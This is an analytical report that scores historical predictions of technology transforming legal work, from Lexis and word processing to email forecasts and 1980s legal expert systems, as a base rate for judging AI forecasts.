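# Past predictions that technology would transform legal practice, and what they say about AI

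## What a prediction about legal technology claims, and how to score it

Legal technology is software that does part of a lawyer's work or helps a lawyer do it. Searchable databases of court decisions reached law offices in the 1970s. Later technologies included programs that apply legal rules, software that sorts documents for lawsuits, online legal forms, IBM's Watson, "smart contracts" that run as code on a shared digital record, and, since late 2022, large language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to read and write ordinary language. For nearly every one of these technologies, someone predicted that lawyers' work would soon change permanently, and some expected much of it to disappear.

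Forecasts that technology would transform the law are hard to check because a single sentence often contains several claims, and one can come true while another fails.

### One forecast, several claims

In November 2014 Jomati Consultants, a British management consultancy for law firms, published a study called *Civilisation 2030*. The trade news site Legal Futures wrote in *Artificial intelligence will cause “structural collapse” of law firms by 2030* that robots and AI would dominate legal practice within 15 years.

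The consultants' own claims are less specific than the headline, which looks easy to check because it has an author, a date and a deadline. They thought it "no longer unrealistic" that workplace robots with AI "could reach the point of general production by 2030", but that is a claim about the machines, not about law firms. They expected each bot "eventually" to do the work of a dozen low-level associates (salaried junior lawyers), but gave no year. They also predicted that routine work would "rapidly descend in cost", that firms would hire far fewer associates, and that the economics of law firms were heading for a "structural revolution". The collapse in the headline comes from an aside about what "some might say".

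If by 2030 software can do most of what a first-year lawyer does, but the large firms have grown and raised their prices, Jomati would have been right about the technology and wrong about its effect on firms. US law firms' prices and legal employment were already rising in early 2026. The hundred largest US firms raised their hourly rates by 9.8% in the first quarter, according to Thomson Reuters Institute's *Law Firm Financial Index* (2026). Employment in US legal services was about 1.237 million in April, up 20,800 in a year and close to a record, as Mehta (2026) reported in *Legal Jobs by the Numbers So Far in 2026*.

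Predictions about legal technology make claims at four levels. *Capability* means that the tool can do the task. For example, a program can find the clause that lets the landlord end an office lease early, about as reliably as a junior lawyer would. *Use* means that lawyers run their leases through the program routinely, not only in a pilot. *Task change* means that the work is done differently, so the junior checks only the clauses the program has marked instead of reading the whole lease. *Effect on prices and jobs* means that the client pays less for a lease review or the firm hires fewer juniors.

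Each level usually requires the one before it, but none is enough to cause the next. The fourth also changes for reasons unrelated to software. Ron Friedmann, a legal technology consultant writing on Prism Legal in 2016, recalled the widespread lay-offs that followed the financial crisis of 2008. In 2025, by contrast, tariffs and regulatory upheaval increased demand for lawyers so much that any fall caused by AI would have been hard to see.

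People who argue about legal technology often make different kinds of claims without noticing. *Waving the White Flag to Our Robot Overlords* (Above the Law, 2014), a reply to Jomati, objected that a profession so slow to update its word processors would hardly hand itself over to robots in 15 years. Tony Williams of Jomati, in Law Times' *Associates threatened by artificial intelligence*, granted that earlier promises about robots had failed, but thought that software able to act on its own made the difference this time. Both could be right, because the first argument is about whether lawyers will use the technology and the second is about what it can do.

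### Who does legal work, and how they sell it

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Lawyers*, counted 864,800 lawyers' jobs in 2024, about half of them in legal services firms and the rest mostly in government, companies or self-employment. Partners own a law firm, and they generally bring in the clients and are responsible for the work. Associates do much of the research, drafting and reading, and some later become partners. Contract lawyers are also licensed, but they work by the hour or the project, often through an agency, with no path to partnership. Paralegals research, organise files and draft documents under a lawyer's supervision; the bureau's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* counts 376,200 of their jobs. Legal secretaries handle typing, filing and calendars.

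The bureau makes its own predictions at the fourth level. It expects lawyers' jobs to grow by 4% between 2024 and 2034. It expects paralegals' jobs to grow hardly at all, and gives AI as one reason.

Large firms make much of their money by billing clients more for associates' hours than the associates cost, which lawyers call leverage. A forecast that machines will take over junior work is therefore also a forecast about partners' incomes.

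Law firms mostly sell their work by the billable hour. Reginald Heber Smith, who ran the Boston firm Hale and Dorr, recommended a "Daily Time Sheet" in the American Bar Association's journal in 1940. According to The Texas Lawbook, lawyers then recorded their time mainly to work out a reasonable fee. In 1958 the association published a pamphlet, *The 1958 Lawyer and His 1938 Dollar*, arguing that lawyers who recorded their time and billed by it earned more. Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026) found that 90% of legal spending still goes through standard hourly rates.

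Under hourly billing, a fee is hours multiplied by rate, so a brief that takes ten hours at $600, roughly the average rate outside the hundred largest firms, costs the client $6,000. If software cuts the work to five hours, the firm receives $3,000 unless it doubles the rate to $1,200 or fills the spare hours with other paid work. But firms collect only about 86% of the nominal value of their associates' hours, because they write off time that clients would not accept. Software can eliminate those unpaid hours first, so the work may change for a while without affecting fees.

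Some of the largest claims about legal software concern *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other its relevant documents. When the documents are electronic, this is called *e-discovery*. Someone must first read the documents to decide which ones the other side must see and which are privileged, meaning confidential in a way that allows a party to withhold them. This reading, called *document review*, has been the main work of contract lawyers. The 2011 forecast that one lawyer would suffice for work that had once taken 500 was about discovery, not about lawyers in general.

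The law also limits who may sell legal help. *Unauthorised practice rules* bar people and companies without a licence from practising law, but their scope is vague. The American Bar Association once tried to write a model definition of legal practice and gave up, as Murphy (2025) notes in *The Changing Landscape of the [Un]Authorized Practice of Law*. Texas defines legal practice to include legal advice and any service that requires legal skill, such as preparing a will or contract, but it exempts software whose makers state clearly that it does not replace a lawyer's advice. North Carolina allows websites that generate documents from a customer's answers, on conditions that include a licensed lawyer's review of every blank template. Lawyers may delegate work if they supervise it and remain responsible, so a law firm can adopt a drafting program that a company could not freely sell to the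 public.

What software can do can even affect what counts as practising law. In *Lola v. Skadden* (2015), a contract lawyer who had reviewed discovery documents sued for overtime pay, which people practising law cannot claim. Both sides agreed in court that someone who does only what a machine could do entirely is not practising law, and the federal appeals court relied on that agreement in letting the claim go forward. Read literally, this reasoning would reduce the work reserved for lawyers each time software improved.

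### Why forecasters start from past cases

Most forecasts come from studying the new tool itself, including what it does, how fast it improves and which tasks it could take over. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the *inside view*. The *outside view* starts with how similar cases turned out, before considering the details of the new one. Those similar cases are the *reference class*, and how often something happened among them is the *base rate*. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman treats the base rate as an anchor, a starting point that the forecaster adjusts for what is special about the new case.

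Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) describes three steps: collecting past projects of the same kind, measuring how far they missed their estimates, and correcting the new estimate accordingly. In 2007 the tram's planners budgeted £498 million, including a 15% allowance on construction costs that they were 90% confident would cover every risk. They based the allowance on a list of things that might go wrong with their own project. Government guidance based on 46 earlier rail projects already showed that 90% confidence required an allowance of about 70%. Half of those projects had overrun by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. The tram opened three years late, on a shorter route, at £776 million. After inflation that was 52% over budget, which is not unusual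 for a rail project.

The method's weak point is the choice of class. At an earlier stage, the same planners had classed the tram as ordinary civil engineering, a category that held three projects, all of them roads. The same problem arises in law, where counting past technologies cannot settle which class AI belongs in. In 2016 Friedmann classed AI with office technology. Personal computers, email, the internet and social media had all spread through large firms without upending them, so he expected AI to bring only incremental change. Thomson Reuters separates generative AI from online research and email, on the ground that those earlier tools did not change the substance of legal work.

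The other difficulty is that there are too few past cases. Flyvbjerg and Budzier want at least 20 to 30 past projects, and legal technology supplies perhaps a dozen families of cases. Even in project management, where data are far richer, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in *Reference class forecasting*, see open questions about the method's validity and limits. A forecaster can use a base rate from legal history as a rough starting point, but not to estimate a probability to the nearest percent.

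Dates need separate care because a technology takes time to spread from first availability to ordinary use, a process called *diffusion*. Someone who predicts that AI will do legal research "by 2030" is predicting both that the tool will work and that lawyers will have adopted it by then.

### The scoring rule

Every case gets the same six entries: who made the prediction, when, the deadline if there was one, the level claimed, the best available measure of the outcome, and a verdict.

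The forecaster's name matters because forecasters have different reasons to be wrong. Flyvbjerg and Budzier separate optimism bias, in which planners deceive themselves, from strategic misrepresentation, in which they distort the figures to win approval. A company with software to sell has a motive for strategic misrepresentation. The choice of measure also matters, because two reasonable measures can give different results. In 2025 the average US law firm raised the rates it charged by 7.3%, yet clients paid less per hour on average than the year before because they had moved work to cheaper firms.

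Each prediction gets one of five verdicts. It *held* if it came true by its deadline and *held late* if it came true afterwards. It *held in part* if it came true for some lawyers, some tasks or only one of the levels claimed. It *failed* if the evidence is against it after its deadline, or after a generous period if the forecaster gave no deadline. It *cannot be scored* if its wording fits any outcome, if no usable measure exists, or if its time is not yet up.

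The table applies the rule to three of Jomati's claims and one more recent claim. In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, said that most tasks of lawyers and other office workers would be "fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months (quoted in Outlook Business, *Microsoft May Launch Its Own AI Model This Year*).

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Level | Best measure | Verdict, December 2026 |
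|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jomati, 2014 | Workplace robots and AI "could" reach general production | 2030 | Capability | Tests of software and lawyers on the same tasks | Cannot be scored: "could" rules nothing out |
| Jomati, 2014 | Routine legal work becomes much cheaper | 2030, by implication | Prices | What clients pay for a routine matter | Cannot be scored yet |
| Jomati, 2014 | Firms need far fewer associates | 2030, by implication | Jobs | Associate hiring at large firms | Cannot be scored yet; US firms' lawyer numbers rose 2.9% in 2025 |
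| Suleyman, 2026 | Most of a lawyer's computer-based tasks fully automated | February to August 2027 | Capability or task change | Share of tasks that lawyers hand over entirely | Cannot be scored yet |

Suleyman's deadline is much more precise than Jomati's, but the level he predicts is no clearer. In the same interview, he spoke of "human-level performance" on professional tasks (Angelo, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*). A model could reach that standard by August 2027 while lawyers still did most of those tasks themselves.

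### Which cases count

This report covers a technology if a named person or organisation publicly predicted its effect on legal work, and if the prediction can be checked against records such as surveys, court rules, company accounts or employment counts. The cases run from the databases of the 1970s to the language models of the 2020s. Some are well-known disappointments, while others, such as word processing and email, were so successful that few people still think of them as legal technology.

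Leaving out successes that drew little attention would distort the base rate, and vivid stories distort judgement even when people can see the rates. In an experiment by Freymuth and Ronan that Collins describes in *The outside view*, people chose between treatments for an invented disease. When a treatment with a 90% success rate came with a story of a patient who did well, 90% of participants chose it, but only 39% did when the story was bad. A good story raised the share choosing a treatment with a 30% success rate from 7% to 78%.

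A list of famous flops would have the same flaw as the unhappy anecdote, and it would also miss changes that affected people other than lawyers. According to Friedmann, firms that adopted personal computers early gained no market advantage and late adopters suffered no penalty, but technology did displace legal secretaries over 15 years, helped by an economic crisis. Anyone who looked only at lawyers would have recorded no effect on jobs.

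The surviving forecasts are still somewhat biased toward bold ones, which are more likely to be printed and remembered. A law partner who told colleagues in 1985 that computers would be useful but change little would have left no record to score.

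## Legal databases, word processing and email

Lawyers now routinely search case law on a screen, draft on a computer and write to clients by email, though each of these practices once had serious doubters.

### Searching the words of the law

The Ohio State Bar Association began to study computerised research in 1964. A year later two of its members, James Preston and William Harrington, defined what they wanted as a "non-indexed, full text, online, interactive" service, according to the law librarians' blog Dewey B Strategic (2014). No existing system met that standard. In 1967 the association set up a non-profit company, which hired Data Corporation of Dayton to adapt software it had written to track photographic equipment for the US Air Force. Mead, a paper manufacturer, bought Data Corporation in 1968, partly for its ink-jet printer. Two years later consultants from Arthur D. Little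 told Mead that a national legal service would sell and would cost $20 million to $30 million to build. Mead launched it as Lexis on 2 April 1973, with four large New York firms as the first subscribers. Wernick's *LEXIS-NEXIS Group* gives the company's history.

Until then, lawyers had found cases mainly through printed digests. Editors at West Publishing, the leading publisher of American court decisions, wrote a short paragraph called a headnote for each point of law in a case and filed it under a numbered topic. A lawyer looked up the topic and followed the headnotes to the cases.

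Full-text search removed the need for an editor because the computer stored the position of every word in every document, apart from about a hundred common words such as "the". *Computerized Research in the Law* (Stewart, 1976), a guide for state attorneys general, described a search about excessive bail. The phrase "habeas corpus" produced 1,638 New York cases, and adding "bail" reduced them to 67. Requiring "excessive" or "unreasonable" within five words of "bail" left eight, and the first was directly on point.

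The computer matched words, so it did not find cases in which the judge had used a different term for the same thing. A 1985 test on lawsuit documents showed how much such searches could miss. *WESTLAW vs LEXIS* (1981), a comparison of the two services, reported that lawyers who already knew the relevant law searched faster because they knew the judges' vocabulary.

When West opened Westlaw in 1975, the database held only headnotes. West's editors argued that headnotes used more consistent language than judges did, so searching them would find more of the relevant cases. Customers who had seen Lexis were not persuaded and wanted the full text, which West supplied from January 1978. *WESTLAW ... an early history* (Voedisch, 2015), written by a member of the development team, calls the original decision an error that took nearly five years to recover from. West later calculated that keeping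 headnotes alongside the full text raised the number of cases found by 15%, which supports the editors' argument, though the figure is the seller's own.

### How long ordinary use took

Edward Gottsman, chief strategist to Lexis head Jerome Rubin, doubted that lawyers would use the service. According to Above the Law, many did refuse in the 1970s because they regarded keyboard work as a secretary's job. Rubin thought lawyers could neither type nor spell and wanted a terminal that did as much of the typing as possible, according to *Online Before the Internet, Part 6* (Bjørner and Ardito, 2004). The company also gave law students free or cheap access and arranged a contest against the Supreme Court's clerks, in which Lexis found more of the relevant cases.

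It was expensive too. In 1976 a firm on the smaller of the two standard plans committed to spending at least $1,000 a month. The firm paid $97 for each peak hour, plus a surcharge of $195 an hour while the computer was searching, and $2,550 to install the first terminal.

Lexis still made a profit within four years. Mead Data Central, the subsidiary that ran it, had revenue of $22.9 million in 1979 and about $100 million in 1983. By then nearly every large law firm, law school and court used the service, about ten years after its launch and nearly twenty after the Ohio study. Small firms came later. From 1979 West let them connect over ordinary telephone lines, and it worked with manufacturers so that the word processors already in their offices could reach Westlaw. Voedisch recalls that Mead believed small firms could never afford such a service and left them to West.

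The best forecast of the period was modest. Stewart reported that participants in an American Bar Association workshop thought computer searching was "here to stay" and expected it to spread through the states as a supplement to other research. They did not predict how many lawyers the country would need.

Legal research changed a good deal. Wernick reports that the early Ohio system cut some searches from days to hours. But printed books lasted longer than people at West had feared. At a meeting in 1974, someone warned that if West followed Lexis online, its books would only die faster. West's president, Dwight Opperman, replied that in that case West had to be the one to kill them. In 1996 West shipped more books than in any previous year. Print declined afterwards, and a museum in Philadelphia eventually built a forty-foot tower out of unused law reports.

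### Word processors and the lawyer's keyboard

Secretaries were the first to use word processors in law offices. Lawyers began typing for themselves later, and reluctantly. Susskind (2010) recalls in *Legal informatics* that when personal computers first appeared on lawyers' desks, cynics thought of them as expensive paperweights and saw no reason for lawyers to become typists.

The change then took about a decade. In surveys of the 500 largest US firms, the share of lawyers with a computer or terminal on the desk rose from 7% in 1986 to 88% in 1995, according to Shiels in *Technology Update*. In some years only a little over a fifth of the firms answered, and firms keen on computers may have been more likely to reply, but this is unlikely to explain such a large rise. By 2002, more than 98% of respondents to the American Bar Association's survey of private practitioners used a computer for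 work (LawNext, 2003). In a 2003 survey by the State Bar of Michigan, lawyers practising alone still lagged other lawyers in office computer use by more than ten percentage points.

The internet spread much faster. Shiels found that 5% of the large firms offered it for legal research in 1992 and 77% in 1995. Lexis had required special terminals and its own network, but by 1995 almost all of these firms had networked their computers.

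### Susskind's email prediction

In *The Future of Law* (1996), Richard Susskind, a British adviser on law and technology, predicted that email would become the main way lawyers and clients communicated. He expected the larger changes he described to take "the next 20 years or so", or until about 2016.

In Susskind's 2010 account, many people responded that he was dangerous and possibly insane, that he should not speak in public, and that he did not understand security or confidentiality. Later versions are more specific. In The Irish Times' *With rise of machines what is future for professions?* (2015), he was accused of "bringing the profession into disrepute". PracticePRO's *Book Review* (2016) attributed that accusation to the Law Society of England and Wales, the solicitors' professional body.

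Printed reactions from the time were milder. Widdison (1996), in *Future Perfect?*, praised the book and said that nobody could judge its accuracy for a decade or more. The Law Society's own magazine told solicitors to read it, according to extracts on a bookseller's page, uRead's *The Future of Law*. In November 1998 Susskind said that many people had thought he was "off my head", but he was talking about online legal guidance, not email (Eastham, 1998, *Interview with Richard Susskind*). This does not disprove the story, since people say things at conferences that they would not print. But the account of hostility to the email prediction depends on the memory of Susskind, whose prediction proved right, and the account of the official rebuke depends on a retelling twenty years after the event.

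The prediction came true by its deadline. By 2015 it was becoming rare for a client to send a query by post. In 1997 more than 90% of the large US firms answering an American Bar Association survey used the internet to communicate with clients, Davidson reported. Britain was further behind. In June 1998, 63% of the practices in a survey had an email address, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Law Firms Embrace Computer Technology* (1998). Only 39% of solicitors had internet access that year, at work or at home, according to a later account in the Law Gazette. These figures do not show what share of letters email replaced.

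The sceptics had a serious concern, because lawyers must keep clients' affairs confidential, but they wrongly assumed that email would stay as it was in 1996. Summan explains in *Legal tech gurus predict imminent changes for lawyers* that Susskind and his son Daniel later called this habit of judging tomorrow's technology by today's standards "technological myopia". Clients also had a say in whether lawyers used email. David Higdon, a consultant who worked on the 1998 British survey, expected them to press their lawyers to communicate electronically.

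Forecasters sympathetic to technology can make a similar mistake. Richard Giering, an engineer on the software behind Lexis, told Bjørner and Ardito a story he had heard from one of the Arthur D. Little consultants. The firm had once advised IBM against making the new dry photocopiers because it expected IBM to sell only about 200 in five years. It had based that estimate on the copying offices already did, without allowing for the copying they would start to do.

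Susskind's larger prediction was less accurate. In *The Future of Law* (1996), he wrote that legal work would become "in large part" an information service, with prices that depended little on lawyers' hours. By 1998 two of the largest London firms, Clifford Chance and Linklaters, were selling online guidance of this kind, but lawyers still sell most of their work by the hour.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Level | Best measure | Verdict |
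|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottsman, before 1973 | Lawyers may not use Lexis | None | Use | Nearly every large firm used it by 1983 | Failed |
| Bar association workshop, reported by Stewart, 1976 | Computer search will spread as a supplement to other research | None | Use | The same, and all large firms answering a 1997 survey | Held |
| Susskind, 1996 | Email becomes the main channel between lawyer and client | About 2016 | Use | Internet contact with clients at over 90% of large US firms answering in 1997; post rare by 2015 | Held |
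| Susskind's critics, by his account | Email is unfit for lawyers and clients | None | Use | The same | Failed |
| Susskind, 1996 | Legal work becomes largely an information service, not priced by the hour | About 2016 | Task change and prices | Online guidance exists; about 90% of spending is still hourly | Held in part |

### Early adopters, late adopters and secretaries

Ron Friedmann claims on Prism Legal that the market neither rewarded early adopters nor punished late ones. This is plausible for large firms, because almost all of them had computers on lawyers' desks within about ten years, so an early start gave a firm only a short lead. Wernick's figures for companies selling legal research fit the same pattern. Lexis's market share fell from 95% in the early 1980s to 60% in 1992, after West caught up despite starting later and choosing the wrong product.

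Friedmann offers no figures, however, and surveys of adoption cannot supply them. A test would compare the profits of firms that bought computers in 1986 with those of similar firms that waited until 1992, including firms that merged or closed in between, which surveys miss. Even if the claim is right, it concerns only competition between firms. When every firm has the same tool, none gains an advantage from it, but their clients may still get quicker answers.

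The claim about legal secretaries matters more for AI because it is the only case here in which Friedmann thinks technology displaced people. His figure of 15 years fits if the count runs from the mid-1990s, when nearly all lawyers in large firms had their own machines, to the crisis of 2008 to 2010. It fits less well if the count starts in the 1980s, when the machines first arrived.

Dorna Moini, who runs the legal software company Gavel, says instead that secretaries stopped retyping documents and took on filings, workflows and contact with clients. Moini adds that office and administrative support jobs peaked at 12.7% of all US employment in 1980. That figure covers every industry, and the peak came before lawyers had computers of their own, so it doesn't show what happened in law offices. The number of legal secretaries per lawyer in each year would be more useful. If that ratio was already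 falling steadily before 2008, technology is the likelier cause, and if it fell only during the crisis, the crisis is likelier. Neither Friedmann nor Moini gives those figures. Friedmann's account is the testimony of an experienced consultant, and it can't yet be scored under the scoring rule.

### Did each technology enlarge the profession?

Moini also argues, as companies selling legal software often do, that people expected six successive technologies, from the typewriter to document automation, to shrink the legal profession, and that it grew every time. Moini names none of the people who made these forecasts, so the forecasts cannot be checked. The recorded doubts about Lexis concerned whether lawyers would use it and what would happen to West's books.

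The dates are a bigger problem for Moini's claim that word processors helped firms take on more work in the 1970s, when the number of US lawyers rose by 76%. Moini dates the first word processing program to 1976. American lawyers normally spend three years in law school, so nearly everyone who had joined the profession by 1980 had enrolled by 1977. Most of the growth was therefore under way before the program could have caused it.

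The number of lawyers grew by nearly 6% a year in the 1970s, when few firms had Lexis, and by about 3% a year over the next two decades, when it became common. This does not show that databases slowed the profession's growth, because comparing a technology's spread with the growth in jobs reveals little about its effect.

The growth in legal work and the spread of legal databases may also have had a common cause. Stewart opened the 1976 guide by noting that American law included more than 3 million decisions and 1.8 million statutes, with about 30,000 new cases and 15,000 new statutes a year. More law creates work for lawyers and makes a searchable database worth buying. In that case, the growth in legal work helped to sell the technology, rather than the technology leading to more work.

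Moini's mechanism is still possible. If software makes legal work cheaper, more people may buy it, and the extra demand may outweigh the hours saved. Mead's expansion could be used to check this, because it added different states' law at different times. Ohio and New York came first, and Pennsylvania, Massachusetts, California and Delaware were scheduled for 1976. If databases enlarged the profession, the number of lawyers should have risen faster in the early states than in similar states added later. Moini makes no such comparison, and without one the profession's growth is evidence only that these technologies did not prevent that growth.

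## Legal expert systems

Lexis and Westlaw found documents for lawyers to read. In the 1980s researchers tried to make computers apply the law as well. They built *expert systems*, programs that follow hand-written if-then rules drawn from statutes or from interviews with experts. The idea came largely from medicine, where Mycin, a program written at Stanford, could help choose antibiotics in the laboratory. Leith (2010) recalls in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* that enthusiasts thought that if rules worked in a field as complex as medicine, they should also work in law, which looked easier.

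### From a statute to an answer

The best-known legal example came from Imperial College London, where a student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. She did this in the summer of 1983 without expert legal help. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) explain in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* that the group chose the Act because it was controversial, fairly self-contained and so new that court rulings had not yet complicated it.

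Section 1(1) deals with children born in the United Kingdom. Simplified, it becomes one rule. A person is a British citizen if:

- the person's birthplace is in the United Kingdom, and
- the birth took place on or after 1 January 1983, when the Act came into force, and
- on the day of the birth, at least one parent was a British citizen or had settled in the country.

Prolog starts from the question and works backwards. It looks for a rule whose conclusion would answer the question and treats each condition of that rule as a smaller question. It tries to answer these using other rules, stored facts or calculation, or by asking the user. The group's published example concerns a boy called Peter.

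1. The user asks whether Peter is a British citizen on 16 January 1984.
2. The program finds the rule and prompts for Peter's date and place of birth. The user enters 3 May 1983 and confirms that he was born in the UK. Comparing dates shows that the Act was already in force.
3. The remaining condition concerns a parent. Another rule provides that a father is a parent, so the program prompts for the father's name, and the user enters William.
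4. William's own citizenship is now the question. He was born in 1952, so different rules apply. The user confirms that just before the Act came into force William was a citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies, the older status, with a right to live in Britain. People in that position became British citizens automatically.
5. The user confirms that Peter has neither renounced nor lost his citizenship, and the program displays the answer: he is a citizen under section 1(1).

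At each prompt, the user can type "why" to see the chain of rules that made the question relevant. After the answer, the user can type "how" to see the rule behind it and the conditions Peter met. The method's main attraction is that a lawyer can compare each step with the statute.

The whole Act came to about 500 rules. By December 1983, about 150 of them, covering the ways to acquire citizenship, ran on a small computer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

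The rules were harder to write than they look. An early version recorded only that one person was the parent of another. Under later sections of the Act, a man counted as the father only of his legitimate children, and a child could become legitimate when the parents married. Whether someone was a parent therefore depended on the date, and Sergot and colleagues had to change every rule that mentioned parents. Once there were hundreds of rules, they found that whether a change was easy was "largely a matter of luck".

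Abandoned babies caused a different problem. The Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in Britain has a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise, but Prolog treats a statement as false when it cannot prove it. If nobody knows who the parents are, a simple translation of the Act into Prolog denies the baby citizenship, the opposite of what Parliament intended. The group worked around this by having the program ask the user extra questions. In doing so, they noticed that the Act makes no provision for a foundling whose parents later turn up and do not qualify. One use they proposed for the method was finding such gaps before a law takes effect.

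### Where the rules run out

The Act also requires some applicants to be of "good character" but does not define the phrase. The program treated such conditions as met and included them in its answer, for example that Peter would be a citizen if he was of good character. This disclosed the assumption but left unresolved the part of the question on which a client is most likely to need a lawyer.

Legal philosophers call such terms *open-textured*. Popple (1990) explains in *Legal Expert Systems* that adding rules from court decisions interpreting a term does not fully solve the problem, because the new rules contain new terms, which are probably open-textured too.

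Even a plain word in a statute can mislead a programmer. *The DataLex Project*, Tyree's account of Australian work on expert systems, cites a statute that applied to "every person". New Zealand's Court of Appeal held that it did not apply to solicitors, which did not much surprise lawyers who knew the field. A programmer could add that exception but could not apply it to other statutes, because in English law and systems derived from it, a court's reading of a word in one Act is not authority for the same word in another.

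Another difficulty is that the program accepts whatever facts the user types. If William denied being Peter's father, it could not weigh his word against the mother's. Tyree describes a case that depended on disputed facts, *Douglass v Lloyds Bank*. In 1927 the survivors of a man named Fenwicke found a receipt showing £3,500 in a bank account that he had opened in 1868, and they claimed the money. The judge concluded that the bank had probably repaid it long before. Fenwicke had been careful with money and had bought shares worth about £3,000 in the early 1870s, the bank kept careful accounts, and people often mislay receipts and get paid anyway. A programmer would have had to foresee those circumstances to write rules that reached the same result.

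Lawyers also have to argue about earlier cases. According to Popple, they claim that an earlier case does not differ significantly from the present one if they like its result, and look for a significant difference if they don't. A program that returns a single answer is of little use in preparing either argument. FINDER, which Tyree and others built for disputes over lost property, compared cases instead of applying rules. It displayed the decided case most similar to the new one, then the most similar case that had gone the other way, and listed the differences for both. An expert still had to decide which features of a case the program should compare.

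### The promises and the money

Some promises of the time were very large. In 1984 Randall Davis, an American AI researcher, called building expert systems "a form of intellectual cloning" and expected it to make expertise "essentially immortal". Robert Kowalski, who led the Imperial group, wrote in 1980 that there was "only one language suitable for representing information", meaning formal logic. Neither was writing specifically about law, but Marek Sergot was when he wrote in 1982 that once the law is expressed in suitable logic, "that formulation can function as a program which interprets the law". Leith quotes all three.

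Sergot and colleagues were more cautious in their 1986 paper. They wrote that they had never meant to build a fully working system and had not attempted the harder problem of simulating legal reasoning. They claimed to have shown the "feasibility and promise" of using Prolog for rules and regulations. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program*, an outside assessment from 2022, also classes the program as a proof of concept.

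In other areas of AI, the slowest part of building an expert system was getting experts to explain what they knew. Sergot and colleagues thought this problem was "almost entirely absent" for legislation because the law is already written down. They remained too confident on this point, since much of a lawyer's expertise is knowing how courts are likely to read a statute, and that knowledge is not in the statute itself. Tyree quotes the passage as an example of what non-lawyers get wrong.

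The money came partly out of fear of Japan. In 1981 the Japanese government announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers for AI with logic programming as their software. Britain declined an invitation to take part and set up its own research effort, the Alvey programme. Alvey spent about £200 million of public money, and companies contributed nearly as much again. Law was a small part of this total, which covered all of Alvey's fields, including proving programs correct and processing natural language.

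People who were there disagree about how much Alvey did for logic programming. Leith remembers funders who "flung money" at the Imperial group and its imitators. In an Archives of IT interview, *Bob Kowalski* (2020), Kowalski says that the programme ignored logic programming at first, that he had to fight for a share of the money, and that competition for it contributed to turmoil in his department. Both men had a stake in how this history was told. The 1986 paper acknowledges support from the Science and Engineering Research Council, a public body. One student translated the Nationality Act in two months, so the fame of that translation, at least, cannot have depended on a large grant.

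Richard Susskind, whose later prediction about email proved right, made the promise with the clearest date. In *Artificial Intelligence, Expert Systems and Law* (1990), he wrote that people generally expected AI to "begin to deliver substantial business benefits" during the 1990s and that, with enough investment, law was "an area of particular promise". He thought less experienced staff could take over complex tasks and firms could charge for the value of a job instead of the hours spent on it.

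The same article lists several reasons for doubt. Returns had so far been low, except from American programs that assembled documents. Few people understood both law and programming. Experts did not want to give up billable time, and nobody knew who would be liable for a program's bad advice. Susskind also expected many systems to fail because the organisations that commissioned them would never really adopt them.

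### Latent damage and magistrates' sentencing

By then Susskind had already built one, the Latent Damage System, which he and Phillip Capper released in 1988. He describes it as the first expert system in law to go on sale. It covered the Latent Damage Act 1986, about six dense pages on how long people have to sue over damage that was hidden at first, such as cracks in a house's foundations. In outline, the owner has six years from the damage or three years from when they could have known about it, whichever ends later, but never more than 15 years from the careless work. Earlier statutes and cases complicate these rules.

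The subject suited a computer because the law was intricate and turned largely on dates, and Capper, who chaired Oxford's law faculty and had written the first book on the Act, could supply the expertise. The user answered questions as if consulting him. The answers selected one of more than two million possible paths through a decision tree, and the program then displayed the last day for starting a claim and the reasoning behind it. Susskind reports that research which had taken hours now took minutes, and that Capper freely admitted that the system often did better than he did. That is believable, since a program checks every condition it is programmed to check. But this is the makers' own account, and Susskind mentions no trial against other lawyers.

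Even here the user had to settle the hardest question, which was when a reasonable owner would have noticed the cracks. Only then could anyone count three years from that date.

Butterworths published the system as a book with two floppy disks. Susskind gives no figures for sales or use. As the 1980s ended, he moved on to what he calls "less ambitious but more practical systems", such as software for managing lawsuits and for finding a firm's earlier work. The system had little effect on practice, most likely because few lawyers met latent damage problems often enough to keep a special program for them.

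David Bainbridge's CASE (Computer Assisted Sentencing in Magistrates' Courts) never went beyond a demonstration. It was designed for magistrates, most of them unpaid citizens without law degrees, who sentence people for lesser crimes in England and Wales. CASE set out the rules for each sentence in order, and a magistrate considering probation could call up the relevant statute and summaries of appeal decisions. Bainbridge argued in 1990 that this structure alone should improve sentencing while leaving magistrates' discretion intact.

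Leith attributes this to a misunderstanding of the magistrates' job. In his view, magistrates did not find technical law difficult and did not want a computer to guide their sentences. Doctors likewise did not use Mycin once it reached the wards, and its creator, Edward Shortliffe, concluded that experts ignore tools that do not fit the way they want to work. But Leith cites no interviews with magistrates about CASE, and a shortage of money or computers in the courts could have had the same result.

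### Leith's attack and the replies

Leith first attacked the Imperial group in *The Computer Journal* in 1986, accusing it of "a muddled view of the legal process". In his later history, he extended the charge to the whole field.

He argues that the builders never found out what lawyers needed. He and John Morison interviewed barristers, who specialise in arguing in court, and found that they valued knowledge of procedure above knowledge of the law itself. One said that the success of almost every case depended on the judge. A program that listed legal rules gave barristers information they rarely lacked.

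He also argues that law takes shape in disputes, where each side develops its reading against the other's. He pictures two lawyers in court, each waving a printout at the judge. Another critic, the legal theorist Robert Moles, went further. Bench-Capon (1994), who himself worked with rule-based programs, sums up Moles's objection as "Law is not rules".

These objections are convincing for litigation but much less so for ordinary administration. Most people who need to know whether they are British citizens never go to court. An official applies section 1(1) to their birth certificates. Barristers see the contested cases, so interviews with them exaggerate how much of the law is in dispute from day to day.

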